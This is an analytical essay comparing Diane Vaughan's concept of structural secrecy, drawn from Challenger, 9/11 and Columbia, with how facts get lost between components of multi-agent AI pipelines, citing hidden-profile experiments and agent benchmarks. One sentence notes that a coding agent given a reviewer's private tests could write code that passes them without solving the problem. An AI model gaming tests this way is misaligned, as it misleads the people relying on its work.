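# Structural secrecy in organizations and the loss of knowledge inside AI pipelines

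## What structural secrecy is, and how it is compared with AI pipelines

Structural secrecy is the way an organization's ordinary structure keeps people in one part of it from knowing or understanding what people in another part are doing, even though nobody is hiding anything. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the concept in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in 1986, killing all seven people aboard.

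Many AI systems are now pipelines, in which developers split a task among several components. Each component is an AI model, tool or data store that does part of the task and passes on its results. A fact that one component has found may never reach the component that needs it, which seems similar to the problem Vaughan described in organizations. If the similarity holds, sociologists and accident investigators have already learned a good deal about how such systems fail and what helps. But the similarity may be only partial, or may not extend to the remedies that matter most.

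### Secrecy that nobody intends

Vaughan gives the fullest short definition in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998). Structural secrecy is the way the structure of organizations and their relations with regulators "impedes knowledge and understanding of activities in the workplace". An outsider may lack knowledge of a fact, or may know the fact without understanding what it means. At NASA, people often knew the facts but missed their meaning. Vaughan observed in *Theorizing disaster* (2004) that everyone knew about the recurring damage to the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets, and that the question was how they defined the risk.

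The causes she lists are ordinary. In a large organization, people in one part can't see most of what happens in the others. Division of labour, hierarchy and geographic dispersion confine knowledge of tasks and goals to the people directly involved. Distance can be social as well as physical, and people at the top and people below them have trouble learning what the other group does. Specialists use language that colleagues elsewhere may misread. Technology changes, and keeping up with somebody else's takes time away from one's own job. Ironically, organizations introduce two other causes as remedies. Rules that send every document to everybody produce piles of unread paper, and executive summaries convey the main points but omit the rest.

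Vaughan first used the phrase for something closer to ordinary secrecy. In 1983 she published a study of Revco, a drugstore chain that had defrauded Ohio's welfare department of more than half a million dollars through computer-generated double billing. As she recounts in *Analogy, Cases, and Comparative Social Organization*, she argued that specialized units in separate places give people somewhere to break rules unobserved, and she called that effect structural secrecy. In the Challenger case she used the same phrase, but no longer to describe how an organization's structure shelters a wrongdoer.

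Vaughan began by looking for an organization that had violated rules, and the official report on the Challenger accident seemed to offer one. It also seemed to show what she calls, in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, "amoral, calculating managers". The phrase echoes the amoral calculator model, a standard theory of corporate crime in which managers break a law when the likely gain is larger than the likely penalty. Some cases fit the model, such as that of the Ford Pinto, where executives weighed the cost of redesigning the car against a price for the lives a redesign would save. But Vaughan also cites a 1989 analysis by Grabosky of 17 cases of misconduct in public bodies, which found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. She compared the three most controversial rule violations in the official account of Challenger with NASA's written procedures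 and found that all three actions had followed the rules. She concluded that the problem was "structural secrecy, not individual secrecy", though her verdict on the managers is still disputed.

The right remedy depends on which diagnosis is correct. If managers calculate what they stand to gain or lose, heavier penalties should change the result. If the structure is at fault, replacing the managers does little, because their successors would hold the same posts and face the same forces.

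Structural secrecy has little to do with intent, as the Presidential Commission that investigated the accident shows. The Commission had three months, so it took on government investigators, who conducted 160 interviews, averaging 40 to 60 transcript pages each, and briefed the commissioners on what was important. The commissioners searched the document archive by key words or names, which cut documents off from their context. As a result, the first volume of their report wrongly says that Leon Ray, a NASA technician, called the booster design unacceptable in 1977. His memo said that making "no change" to the design was unacceptable, and it listed changes that would be acceptable. Vaughan watched videos of the hearings and was convinced that the commissioners were trying hard to find out what had happened. She attributed their mistakes to production pressure and to structural secrecy within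 the Commission.

Structural secrecy was one of three factors in her explanation of the normalization of deviance, the gradual process by which a group comes to treat a departure from what it expected as normal and acceptable. She held that none of the three was sufficient alone. Engineers and managers in the work group responsible for the boosters came to share the belief that the damage was an acceptable risk, a process she calls the production of culture. The work group also operated within a culture of production, a set of beliefs about what counts as proper work. This culture combined NASA's old insistence on rigorous engineering with concern for cost and schedule and with strict rule-following. To people who held those beliefs, continuing to fly looked like correct conduct. She uses structural secrecy to explain why nobody outside the work group stepped in over so many years. Applying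 structural secrecy to AI without the two cultures leaves out two of her three factors.

### A simple AI pipeline

In an invented example, a hospital wants to know whether it can keep using its infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient's vein at a set rate, for another two years. It gives the question to an AI pipeline. The pipeline's central component, the orchestrator, divides the task, instructs the other components and combines their results. Like most of the others, it runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text using patterns learned from a very large body of writing.

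The orchestrator starts two agents. An agent is a component in which a language model chooses and takes actions toward a goal, such as opening a file or running a search. Agent A goes through the hospital's maintenance records, and Agent B searches the manufacturer's safety notices using a retriever. The retriever returns the passages closest to a query but cuts them off from the surrounding text, as the Commission's key words did. Each agent writes half a page for the orchestrator. A summarizer turns the two half-pages into a draft recommendation, a reviewer agent checks the draft, and a manager at the hospital reads the final page.

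Facts go missing in such a system because a language model works only from its training and its context window, the limited text it can take into account at one time. Even if agents A and B are copies of the same model, A has no access to what B has read unless a message or shared file conveys it. A component's full record is everything it saw and did. A handoff is the message, summary or file that it passes on in place of the full record. Agent A's full record might be 300 pages long and its handoff half a page.

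An agent working on its share of the task corresponds to the work group at NASA, the handoff to the briefing, and the reviewer agent to the review board. The reviewer also shares the board's information dependency, meaning that it relies on the party it reviews for the facts it needs to judge that party. Vaughan's ordinary sources of secrecy have counterparts in AI pipelines too.

| Source of secrecy | In an organization | In a pipeline |
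|---|---|---|
| Division of labour | Each work group handles one part of the shuttle | Each agent handles one part of the task |
| Hierarchy | Managers see recommendations more than the work behind them | The orchestrator sees results more than the work behind them |
| Distance | Offices in different states | Separate context windows |
| Specialized language | Engineering terms that outsiders misread | Codes and labels that one component writes and another misreads |
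| Condensed reports | Briefings and executive summaries | Handoffs |

Some of these matches are closer than others. A work group at NASA lasted for years, long enough to form habits and beliefs, while agent A may exist for ten minutes. An engineer who doubts a briefing can call a friend in the other office, but a component usually has only the channels its designers gave it.

### What it means to say that a group knew

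Suppose agent A has read that a hospital's pumps run software version 4.1, and agent B has read a notice that version 4.1 can make a pump stop without sounding an alarm. Neither agent finds its own fact worrying, so neither includes it in a handoff, and the final page recommends keeping the pumps. Together the two facts show that the pumps are dangerous, but no agent had both. Can the pipeline be said to have known about the danger?

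The vocabulary for answering this comes from computer science. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, wanted a way to reason about networks of processors. What a processor knows, on their account, depends only on its local history (the information it started with and the events it has observed since), and it can know only what is true. The definition takes no position on whether processors have minds, which makes it convenient for software. For a group and a claim φ they distinguish several levels:

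- Distributed knowledge, D(φ): someone who knew everything that each member knows would know φ.
- Someone's knowledge, S(φ): at least one member knows φ.
- Everyone's knowledge, E(φ): every member knows φ.
- Common knowledge, C(φ): every member knows φ, every member knows that every member knows φ, and so on without end.

Each level implies the weaker ones, so that C(φ) ⇒ E(φ) ⇒ S(φ) ⇒ D(φ) ⇒ φ.

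Leaving other faults aside, the hospital case has four possibilities, since the pumps run version 4.1 or another version, and version 4.1 is faulty or sound. Agent A can rule out the two possibilities in which the pumps run another version, but it cannot rule out that 4.1 is sound. Agent B can rule out the two in which 4.1 is sound, but it cannot rule out that the hospital runs another version. A member knows a claim when the claim is true in every possibility that member cannot rule out, so neither agent knows that the hospital's pumps are dangerous. A claim is distributed knowledge when it is true in every possibility that remains after all the members' evidence is combined. Here only one possibility remains, and in it the pumps are dangerous, so D(φ) holds and S(φ) does not.

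If A sends B a message with the version number, B can draw the conclusion, and S(φ) holds. If B writes back with the conclusion and the message arrives, E(φ) holds as well. But B cannot tell whether its reply arrived, so B does not know that A knows. If A sends an acknowledgement and it arrives, B will know that A knows, but A will not know that the acknowledgement arrived. Halpern and Moses show that when delivery is not guaranteed, no exchange of messages produces common knowledge.

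A puzzle in the same paper shows why the difference between E and C matters. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each sees the other's but not their own. Both therefore know that at least one of them is muddy. But Alice might be clean for all she knows, in which case Bob would see no mud, so she can't be sure that he knows it too. Their father then says aloud that at least one of them is muddy, and asks repeatedly whether either can prove that they are muddy. Both say no the first time. From Bob's "no" Alice can work out that he sees mud, which must be hers. Bob can reason likewise, so both say yes the second time. It would not have helped if the father had told each of them privately, which is what an orchestrator does when it sends the same warning separately to every component.

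The hospital needs much less than this. Only one component that can act on the danger has to know of it. Halpern and Moses use the term "fact discovery" for the step up from distributed knowledge. Their example is deadlock, a state in which processors wait for one another and none can proceed. The system has distributed knowledge of the deadlock, but no processor knows of it until a detection algorithm finds it. Much of what Vaughan describes is an organization with no equivalent of that algorithm.

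Distributed knowledge is not always what the members would know once they had talked, although *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015) describes it in nearly those words. In *Resolving Distributed Knowledge* (2016), Ågotnes and Wáng call this a misconception. Their counterexample is the claim "p is true and agent 1 does not know p". Two agents can have distributed knowledge of this claim, but agent 1 can never come to know it, because learning p makes the second half false. Similarly, in the hospital example, "The pumps are dangerous and neither agent knows it" is distributed knowledge between A and B until they talk, and then it stops being true. Ågotnes and Wáng therefore introduce a separate operator for what holds after the members have shared everything. The operator does not let the logic express anything new, because every formula that contains it is equivalent to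 one without it, as *Resolving Asynchronous Distributed Knowledge* (2026) explains. For plain facts, such as the state of a pump, the problem does not arise, and full sharing turns distributed knowledge into common knowledge, as in the examples in *Learning What Others Know* (2021).

An obvious fix is to give all components one shared file store. Halpern and Moses point out that if processors share a memory and their knowledge is based on its contents, all the levels of knowledge become the same, whereas with separate memories they differ. A pipeline with a shared store falls somewhere in between, since the store may contain both facts while each component works only from the part it has loaded. The logic also assumes that each member knows everything that follows from its information, but a real agent, like a real engineer, can have both facts in view and fail to connect them. The logic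 therefore captures the "knowledge" in Vaughan's definition but not the "understanding".

American criminal law can treat a company as knowing something that no single employee fully knows. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, James McDonough, a customer of the Bank of New England, withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing one teller several checks for less than $10,000 each. The bank was required to report cash transactions above $10,000 but did not report these, and a jury convicted it. The trial judge had told the jurors that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. If employee A knew one facet of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, the bank knew them all. The bank objected on appeal that this invited a conviction for "negligently maintaining a poor communications network", and that a company does not possess an item of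 knowledge when one part of it has half and another part has the other half. Judge Bownes (1987), in *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.*, rejected the objection. He reasoned that companies compartmentalize knowledge, and that the aggregate of the compartments is what the company knows.

The court counted distributed knowledge as the company's knowledge. This is easier to defend as a rule about responsibility than as a description of what happens inside a bank. Facts that nobody has put together cannot prompt anybody to act, so the bank's lawyers had a point. But the trial judge said only that the bank was "deemed" to know, and a company that escaped liability whenever its departments failed to share information would have a reason to keep them from sharing it. The conviction also did not rest on pooled knowledge alone. According to a former teller, the head teller, Patricia Murphy,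 knew that the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". The jury also had to find willfulness, either in an employee or in the bank's flagrant indifference to its duties.

The two questions are also distinct for a pipeline. The hospital may well be answerable for everything in its pipeline's logs, but an engineer repairing the pipeline needs to find out which component had which fact, whether any component had both, and whether that component could have acted on them.

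### Analogy as a method

In *NASA Revisited*, Vaughan (2006) uses analogy to decide how far a theory of one kind of organization applies to something else. She defines analogy as correspondences in some particulars between things that are otherwise unlike, and says the extent of the agreement is "an empirical question". She takes from Hesse, a philosopher of science, the idea that analogy extends a theory into a new domain and lets it make predictions there.

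The method has fairly strict rules. A researcher picks a case because it resembles earlier ones, but explains it on its own terms before comparing it with them. The starting theory suggests where to look but does not determine the findings. Differences should get as much attention as similarities, since a difference can show that the case was never an example of what is being studied. Vaughan chose Challenger as an example of misconduct and found that it wasn't one. She also found that some ideas applied more widely than she had expected. Structural secrecy and missed warning signs appeared in the Revco fraud, in the break-up of couples and at NASA, and she sees the same pattern in national security before the attacks of September 11, 2001.

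She compares such different things because she holds that all forms of organization share certain characteristics. Some are structural, such as hierarchy, division of labour, goals and normative standards. Others are processes, such as socialization, conflict, competition, cooperation, power and culture. Designers can build the structural characteristics into a pipeline, but it is much less clear whether a pipeline has anything that deserves to be called socialization or culture. This suggests that structural secrecy will carry over to pipelines better than the production of culture will, though that prediction could be wrong.

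Such predictions are easier to test in pipelines than in organizations. Nobody can rerun the weeks before the Challenger launch with fuller briefings, but the hospital can run its pipeline a hundred times and give the reviewer the full records instead of the handoffs in half of the runs. If the reviewer catches the pump fault only when it has the full records, the handoffs caused the failure. If it misses the fault either way, structural secrecy doesn't explain the failure, and the cause may be something else, such as how the model handles long documents.

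Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) apply structural secrecy to the people in companies that build AI, so their argument needs no analogy between people and software. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, they list it as one of four mechanisms, alongside production pressure, false assurance from past success and the erosion of independent oversight. They argue that safety teams, product teams and leadership work with different incentives and information, so a safety researcher's concern may never reach or influence a decision to release a model.

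The evidence for this part of their case is thin, consisting largely of the public departures of safety researchers who said that their companies put products before safety. If a researcher resigns because leadership overruled a warning, the warning did reach leadership, which points to production pressure more than to secrecy. Barkett and colleagues concede that the record fits both drift toward failure and organizations learning under difficult conditions. They add that an O-ring is far easier to inspect than the relevant properties of an AI system.

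Secrecy among a pipeline's components is separate from secrecy among a company's departments and needs its own evidence. A company whose departments talk constantly can still ship a pipeline whose reviewer never sees a full record. Both kinds of secrecy can also affect the same information. When a company's safety team reads an agent's summary of test results, a troubling result has to get through the handoff inside the pipeline and then the company's hierarchy before it reaches anyone who can delay a release.

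## Facts held in different places that are never combined

In the months before the al-Qaeda attacks of 11 September 2001, American intelligence and law enforcement officers were in much the same position as agents A and B in the hospital example.

### The summer of 2001

*The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, describes an FBI agent in Phoenix who noticed that a surprising number of people of interest to investigators were attending aviation schools in Arizona. In July 2001 he sent a memo to FBI headquarters and to two agents in New York, suggesting that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. He recommended that the FBI list the schools, contact them and discuss his theory with the other intelligence agencies. The managers he addressed at headquarters did not see the memo until after the attacks, though no rule seems to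 have kept it from them.

The memo would have been most useful to FBI agents in Minneapolis. On 15 August they began investigating Zacarias Moussaoui, who knew little about flying but wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. Immigration officers arrested him for overstaying his visa. The agent on the case suspected a hijacking plan and wanted to search Moussaoui's laptop. The warrant required evidence that Moussaoui was working for a foreign power, and lawyers at headquarters thought the agent had too little.

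The FBI could have obtained that evidence before the attacks. Ahmed Ressam, a convicted terrorist who was already cooperating with investigators, recognized Moussaoui from the training camps in Afghanistan, but the FBI learned this only after the attacks. British officials had received the FBI's request for help in August and treated it as one inquiry among many. Two days after the attacks, they had intelligence that Moussaoui had trained in an al-Qaeda camp. The 9/11 Commission concluded that either Ressam's identification or the British intelligence would have ended the dispute over the warrant.

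The CIA knew about two of the future hijackers long before the FBI did. Its officers tracked Khalid al-Mihdhar to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur in January 2000 and learned that he had an American visa. In March a cable reported that his companion, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. Several officers opened the cable, but none acted on it, and nobody put either man on the State Department's watchlist. One CIA official, whom the Commission calls "John", compared the agency's habits to a zone defence. Its officers covered regions, so they could lose track of a suspect who left one, whereas FBI agents followed a person from the beginning of a case to the end.

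On 11 June 2001, FBI and CIA staff met in New York. An FBI analyst, "Jane", showed surveillance photographs from Kuala Lumpur to agents investigating the bombing of the USS *Cole*, an American warship. The agents asked why someone had taken the pictures and where the rest were. Jane didn't know. She had found some intelligence reports about the Kuala Lumpur meeting, but they carried a warning against sharing them with criminal investigators without permission, so she withheld them. A CIA analyst in the room, "Dave", knew about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight, but nobody asked him what he knew and he didn't volunteer it. He later said he had no authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information, while Jane said she had assumed he would speak up if he had the answers. Mihdhar received a new visa two days after the New York meeting and landed in the city on 4 July.

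An FBI analyst on loan to the CIA, "Mary", did put the facts together in August. She had been going through the old cables in her free time, and when she found the one about Los Angeles, she understood at once what it meant. But Jane marked the request to find Mihdhar as routine, which gave the New York office 30 days to respond. She also told an experienced *Cole* investigator that he could not join the search because of "the wall" between intelligence and criminal work. She had misunderstood the rules, which allowed him to take part. The search went instead to a single agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead.

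One good meeting might not have prevented the attacks. The Commission did not think that prompt action on the Phoenix memo would have uncovered the plot, though it might have led the FBI to take Moussaoui more seriously. Finding Mihdhar and Hazmi in the last weeks would have required luck as well as skill. Some of the failures also happened after the facts had reached the same person. George Tenet, the head of the CIA, was receiving the summer's alarming reports about al-Qaeda, and on 23 August his staff briefed him on Moussaoui under the title "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". In the terms of Vaughan's definition, he had the knowledge but not the understanding, since he saw no link to al-Qaeda and regarded it as the FBI's case.

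CIA officers missed another connection inside their own agency. In the spring they had reports of a man called Mukhtar who seemed to be planning attacks. In June they had a report that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the plot's organizer, was recruiting people to go to the United States. A cable on 28 August said Mohammed's nickname was Mukhtar, but nobody connected it with the earlier reports. A branch that caught fugitives had taken over responsibility for Mohammed, so no unit was responsible for analyzing new information about him.

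*Foresight — and Hindsight*, another chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, offers a more general explanation. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center had never listed the signs of a plot to use aircraft as weapons, such as suspects training to fly large jets. As a result, the warning system was not set up to flag the Phoenix memo or Moussaoui's arrest. A computer scientist might say that the agencies had distributed knowledge but no procedure for fact discovery.

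### Why groups discuss what everybody already knows

Secrecy rules and agency boundaries explain much of this, but groups can fail to combine what their members know even without either. Psychologists study the problem using group tasks called hidden profiles, in which the facts everyone shares favour a wrong answer and members can find the right one only by pooling what each knows privately.

Stasser and Titus began this line of research with *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). They asked students in groups of four to choose the best of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. When every student read all of this information, 83% of the groups chose A. In other groups, Stasser and Titus divided the same facts so that each student saw all four of A's bad points but only two of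 the good ones. In one version, each student also saw all of B's good points and just one of the bad. The four students together still had the complete profiles, but across all the groups with divided facts, only 18% chose A.

Discussion did not correct the students' first impressions. In the version that favoured B, 61% of students preferred B before they talked and 75% afterwards, even though the experimenters had warned them that other members might have different information. Only seven of the groups with divided facts chose A, and each of those included at least two students who had preferred A from the start.

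Stasser and Titus explain this with a model of biased sampling. People don't mention everything they know, so a fact is more likely to come up when more members know it. If each member has a probability p of mentioning any given fact, then a fact known to n members comes up with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 30%, a fact known to one person comes up 30% of the time, and a fact known to four comes up about 76% of the time. Members also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, and in a hidden profile the facts they share lead them to prefer the wrong option. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008) note in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* that later work has added information overload and slanted memory as causes.

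Discussing facts that everyone in a group already knows does little to improve the group's decision. In Winquist and Larson's *Information pooling* (1998), groups of three tried to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about facts that all members knew, but only the amount of discussion of facts that only some members knew affected the quality of their decisions.

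The sampling arithmetic doesn't depend on human psychology, so it should apply to any set of components that each pass on only a few of their facts. But forgetting should be much less of a problem for a language model that has a short list of facts in its context window.

### HiddenBench

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave hidden profiles to groups of AI agents. Of the 65 tasks in their benchmark, HiddenBench, they wrote three, adapted five from experiments on people and had GPT-4.1 generate the other 57. From 200 candidates, they kept only those that GPT-4.1 agents usually solved when given all the facts but rarely solved alone with only their own share.

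In one of the tasks, four agents must decide where to evacuate a village. They can go to West City over a bridge, to East Town through a tunnel, or to North Hill by a driveway or walking trails. All four know that West City has well-supplied hotels and that East Town offers shelter and volunteers. They also know that the school on North Hill lacks privacy and that a mudslide has blocked the trails there. On those facts North Hill looks worst. Each agent also has one fact of its own:

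- Agent 1 knows that the river is just below the bridge.
- Agent 2 knows that a dam upstream is about to release water.
- Agent 3 knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- Agent 4 knows that a massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

Agents 1 and 2 together can work out that the bridge is about to flood, and agents 3 and 4 that a fire blocks the way at the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which people can still reach by the driveway. As with the two halves of the pump problem, none of the four private facts is decisive alone, so an agent has little reason to think the others need its fact.

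Li and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. On average, single agents with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time, while groups whose agents had the facts divided among them chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67.1% in groups and 98.1% with full information. Models that reasoned better alone did not reliably do better in groups, and the GPT-5 versions did not score much higher than the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini. The models date from 2025, so their exact scores are weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would perform.

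People also find these tasks hard. Li and colleagues had 96 participants work in groups of four on three of the tasks, including the evacuation. When the facts were divided among the group, 12.5% of answers were right before a 15-minute chat and 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. On the same tasks, GPT-4.1 went from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% when it had all the facts. Discussion closed a little over half of the gap for people and a little under a third of it for GPT-4.1, so the model was worse than the participants at combining divided facts, although it was better at using a complete set.

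Stasser and Titus had told their students that others might have different information. Li and colleagues did not tell their agents this, and asked them to keep each message to a sentence or two, which may have made the task harder. Changing the instructions helped only partly. Telling GPT-4.1 agents that others might have different information raised accuracy on the three tasks to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Adding rounds of discussion did not solve the problem either, since accuracy peaked at 23.3% after 15 rounds and fell to 13.3% after 20.

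Larger groups mostly did worse. Discussion raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven. But groups of six did better than groups of five, and Li and colleagues used only five tasks for each of the larger sizes. The tasks also become harder as groups grow, because every agent holds a fact that the answer depends on. If each fact has an 80% chance of coming up, all of them come up about half the time in a group of three and about a fifth of the time in a group of seven. Adding specialists to a pipeline lowers the chance in the same way when the answer depends on something from each of them.

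Organizations often appoint a devil's advocate to break up premature agreement, and Li and colleagues tried this by instructing some agents to dissent. One dissenter in a group of four raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2%, but accuracy was lower with more than one. GPT-5-Mini scored zero with no dissenters and 36.1% with two or three. A single dissenter cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy from 88.9% to 30.6%. A designer can't assume this remedy will carry over from one model to another, let alone from a committee to a pipeline.

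Li and colleagues ran further tests on 18 of the tasks to find out whether the agents were failing to share facts or failing to use them. In one test, each agent's first message contained everything it knew. In another, an extra agent followed each round with a summary of what the others had disclosed. The researchers also designed a protocol in which, for two rounds, each agent states one or two relevant facts and one reason the leading option may be wrong. Each agent then sums up the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and votes.

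| Condition | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% | 4.3% |
| Extra agent summarizes each round | 24.1% | 71.3% | not tested |
| Exchange, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% | 74.3% |
| Forced disclosure of all facts | 92.6% | 98.2% | not tested |

Forced disclosure nearly eliminated the failures, so the agents could use the facts once they had them. The exchange protocol came fairly close to that result without requiring agents to disclose everything. But it combines sharing with a little dissent, so the test doesn't show which of the two reduced the failures.

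The scores for ordinary discussion in this table are oddly low. Gemini-2.5-Flash averaged 55.0% on the full benchmark but only 17.3% here, a larger drop than a random sample of tasks would normally produce. The baseline runs may have differed in some other way, which would make the true improvement smaller than it looks. Even so, 92.6% is far above any score GPT-4.1 groups achieved by talking freely.

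### When the orchestrator holds the fact

The agents in HiddenBench are equals, but in many pipelines the orchestrator has more information than the agents it instructs and must pass the relevant facts to them. In the hospital pipeline, Agent B can hardly determine which safety notices matter if the orchestrator's instructions omit that the hospital wants to keep the pumps for two more years.

*PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models brief other agents. In each of 110 scenarios, a model receives a list of roles, such as coder and reviewer, and between 7 and 13 fragments of information in random order. The model must give each role every fragment it needs and no others, both by listing the fragments and by writing the instructions. One fragment is always a distraction useful only to the orchestrator, such as a tip on writing prompts. The 33 models tested got everything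 right 17.2% of the time on average. GPT-5.5 was well ahead at 62.0%, and the best Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, scored 31.4%.

A low score can mean that a model shared too much rather than too little, because a single extra fragment also counts as a failure. Over-sharing was very common, with an average of about two misplaced fragments per scenario when models listed fragments by role. This sometimes does real harm. For example, if the orchestrator gives a coder the private tests meant for the reviewer, the coder can write a program that passes those tests without solving the problem. Withholding some information from components is deliberate and useful, and sharing everything has other drawbacks too.

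But models also left out needed facts, often general background. Depending on how Sun and colleagues arranged the roles, models omitted the shared background fragment for 12% to 39% of the working roles that needed it and 17% to 45% of the reviewing roles. Reviewers lacked it more often than workers in nine of the ten arrangements. This is almost the reverse of a hidden profile, in which group members discuss the facts they share and neglect those only one of them holds. An orchestrator seems to match each fragment to the role it most obviously concerns and to overlook what every role needs.

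Sun and colleagues scored the instructions but did not run the agents that would have received them. The consequences are easier to see in *AppSci-Bench*, where Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) test whether models can build AI agents for business customers. In their own system, an orchestrator talks to a simulated customer and then delegates the programming to a coding agent, which sees only what the orchestrator writes to it.

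One program built by Claude Opus 4.8 was supposed to check contracts for policy violations. The orchestrator had the exact format of the incoming documents, including `file_data`, the name of the field that holds their contents. Its instructions to the coding agent mentioned attached files but left out that name. The coding agent guessed other names, and the finished program never read the contract it was meant to review. It scored 0.37, while a similar build whose instructions mentioned file data scored 0.50.

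Srivastava and colleagues found losses of this kind in 29 of 292 builds, or about 10%. That is a minimum, because they could count only details with an exact name to search for, not a lost business rule or a customer's half-remembered answer. Of the 29 losses, 24 came from the contract-checking task. Stronger models lost the field less often. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost it in the 18 builds each made for tasks with attachments, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each lost it four times and the weakest model lost it eight times.

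Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always read the attachments when they worked in their makers' own coding tools, where the same agent read the specification and wrote the code. The failure therefore required a handoff, though a handoff did not always cause it. Srivastava and colleagues plan to give the coding agent the specification as a file. The orchestrator would then no longer decide what to pass on, at least for facts that the designers know in advance will matter.

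### Asking and volunteering

The simulated customer in AppSci-Bench is rather like Dave at the New York meeting, except that it answers when asked. It describes the task broadly and gives details only in response to questions. Claude Opus 5 obtained 65% of the relevant requirements, the most of any model, while human builders obtained 83%. The comparison is rough because there were only two people per task and they had an AI assistant. The people returned to the customer throughout the job, typically for more than 20 exchanges, whereas the models tended to ask their questions first and then build. Halfway through a job, a person thinks of questions that would not have occurred to them at the start.

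*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) examined asking and telling separately. The models were newer than those in HiddenBench but fairly small (two versions of Qwen3.5 and one of Gemma 4). In one test, one agent knows an error code and another has the manual that says what to do about each code. Messages are limited to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the manual holder can't send everything. The Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly when the agent with the code asked first, but the 27-billion-parameter version got only 74 right when the manual holder sent whichever entries fitted. When the manual holder already knew the code, both methods scored 100. Asking helps when the holder of a fact can't tell which fact the other party needs, as the Phoenix agent couldn't.

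However, models don't always ask useful questions. Gemma left the code out of its question in 32 of 50 exchanges, so asking didn't improve its results.

What an agent volunteers matters as much as whether it does. Suppose one agent knows which of two equally common connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the warehouse sent. If each reports only its estimate of the chance that the two match, both will say 50%, and nobody learns anything. If they report the connector types, the question is settled. Chu and Shen measure what such reports lose as

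loss = H(Y | R) − H(Y | E),

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the outcome Y, R is the set of probability reports and E is the underlying evidence. Here the reports leave one full bit of uncertainty and the evidence leaves none, so the loss is one bit, which is all there was to know. In a more realistic version with several product specifications, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, and passing on the specifications gave it in all 60. When the agents' evidence is independent, as with three sensors that each take a noisy reading of the same machine, probabilities can be enough. They fail when the facts mean something only in combination, as in the evacuation task and the hospital. A pipeline in which agents A and B reported only how worried they were about the pumps would report that all was well.

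The main lesson of 2001 and of the hidden-profile experiments carries over to pipelines. Designers can't count on components to bring out unshared facts, so they have to build in steps that make components ask for and volunteer them. This may be easier in software, because a line of code can make an agent begin by reporting all the information it has, which nobody could have made Jane and Dave do at their meeting. In small tasks, at least, agents then use the shared information well. They may not do as well with larger amounts. When Chu and Shen delivered a complete manual of 1,024 entries in compressed form, the larger Qwen model misread it in 3 of 25 cases, and got all 25 right only when they allowed it to reason for longer.

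Telling people or agents to ask questions and volunteer information doesn't remove a permission barrier. Dave believed he wasn't allowed to answer, and an agent may have no access to a file or no channel to the component that needs it. The instructions also work best when someone can foresee the question. In the hospital, agent B could ask agent A which software version the pumps run before searching the safety notices, and would then recognize the notice about version 4.1 as alarming. But B or the pipeline's designer has to think of that question. Otherwise, A's handoff must already include the version number, even though A has no reason to think it matters.

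## Findings that lose content and doubt as they are summarized

A finding can lose its authors' reservations on the way to the people who need it. This happened at NASA in January 2003, after a piece of foam damaged the space shuttle Columbia. Investigators later had the engineers' analysis, their slides and a transcript of the managers' meeting, so they could see where each reservation disappeared.

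### Columbia's debris assessment

About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank and hit the left wing. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, very hot air got into the damaged wing and melted its aluminium structure. Columbia broke up, killing all seven people aboard.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) describes how engineers at Boeing, a NASA contractor, spent the first weekend of the flight estimating the damage. They used a model called Crater, which calculates how deeply debris will penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Its inputs are the size, density and speed of the debris and the strength and density of the tile. Engineers had tested Crater on pieces no larger than 3 cubic inches, and NASA normally used it for small debris such as ice. The Board's best estimate for the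 foam was 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times the size of the largest piece tested, and the engineers at the time thought it was 640 times that size. Crater could still produce an estimate for foam that large, but nobody knew how accurate it would be.

Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile was thick, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this result. They regarded Crater as conservative because it had predicted deeper holes in tests than the debris actually made, and its formula did not account for the denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. But those tests had used small pieces of debris, which was also why the model was doubtful for a large block of foam.

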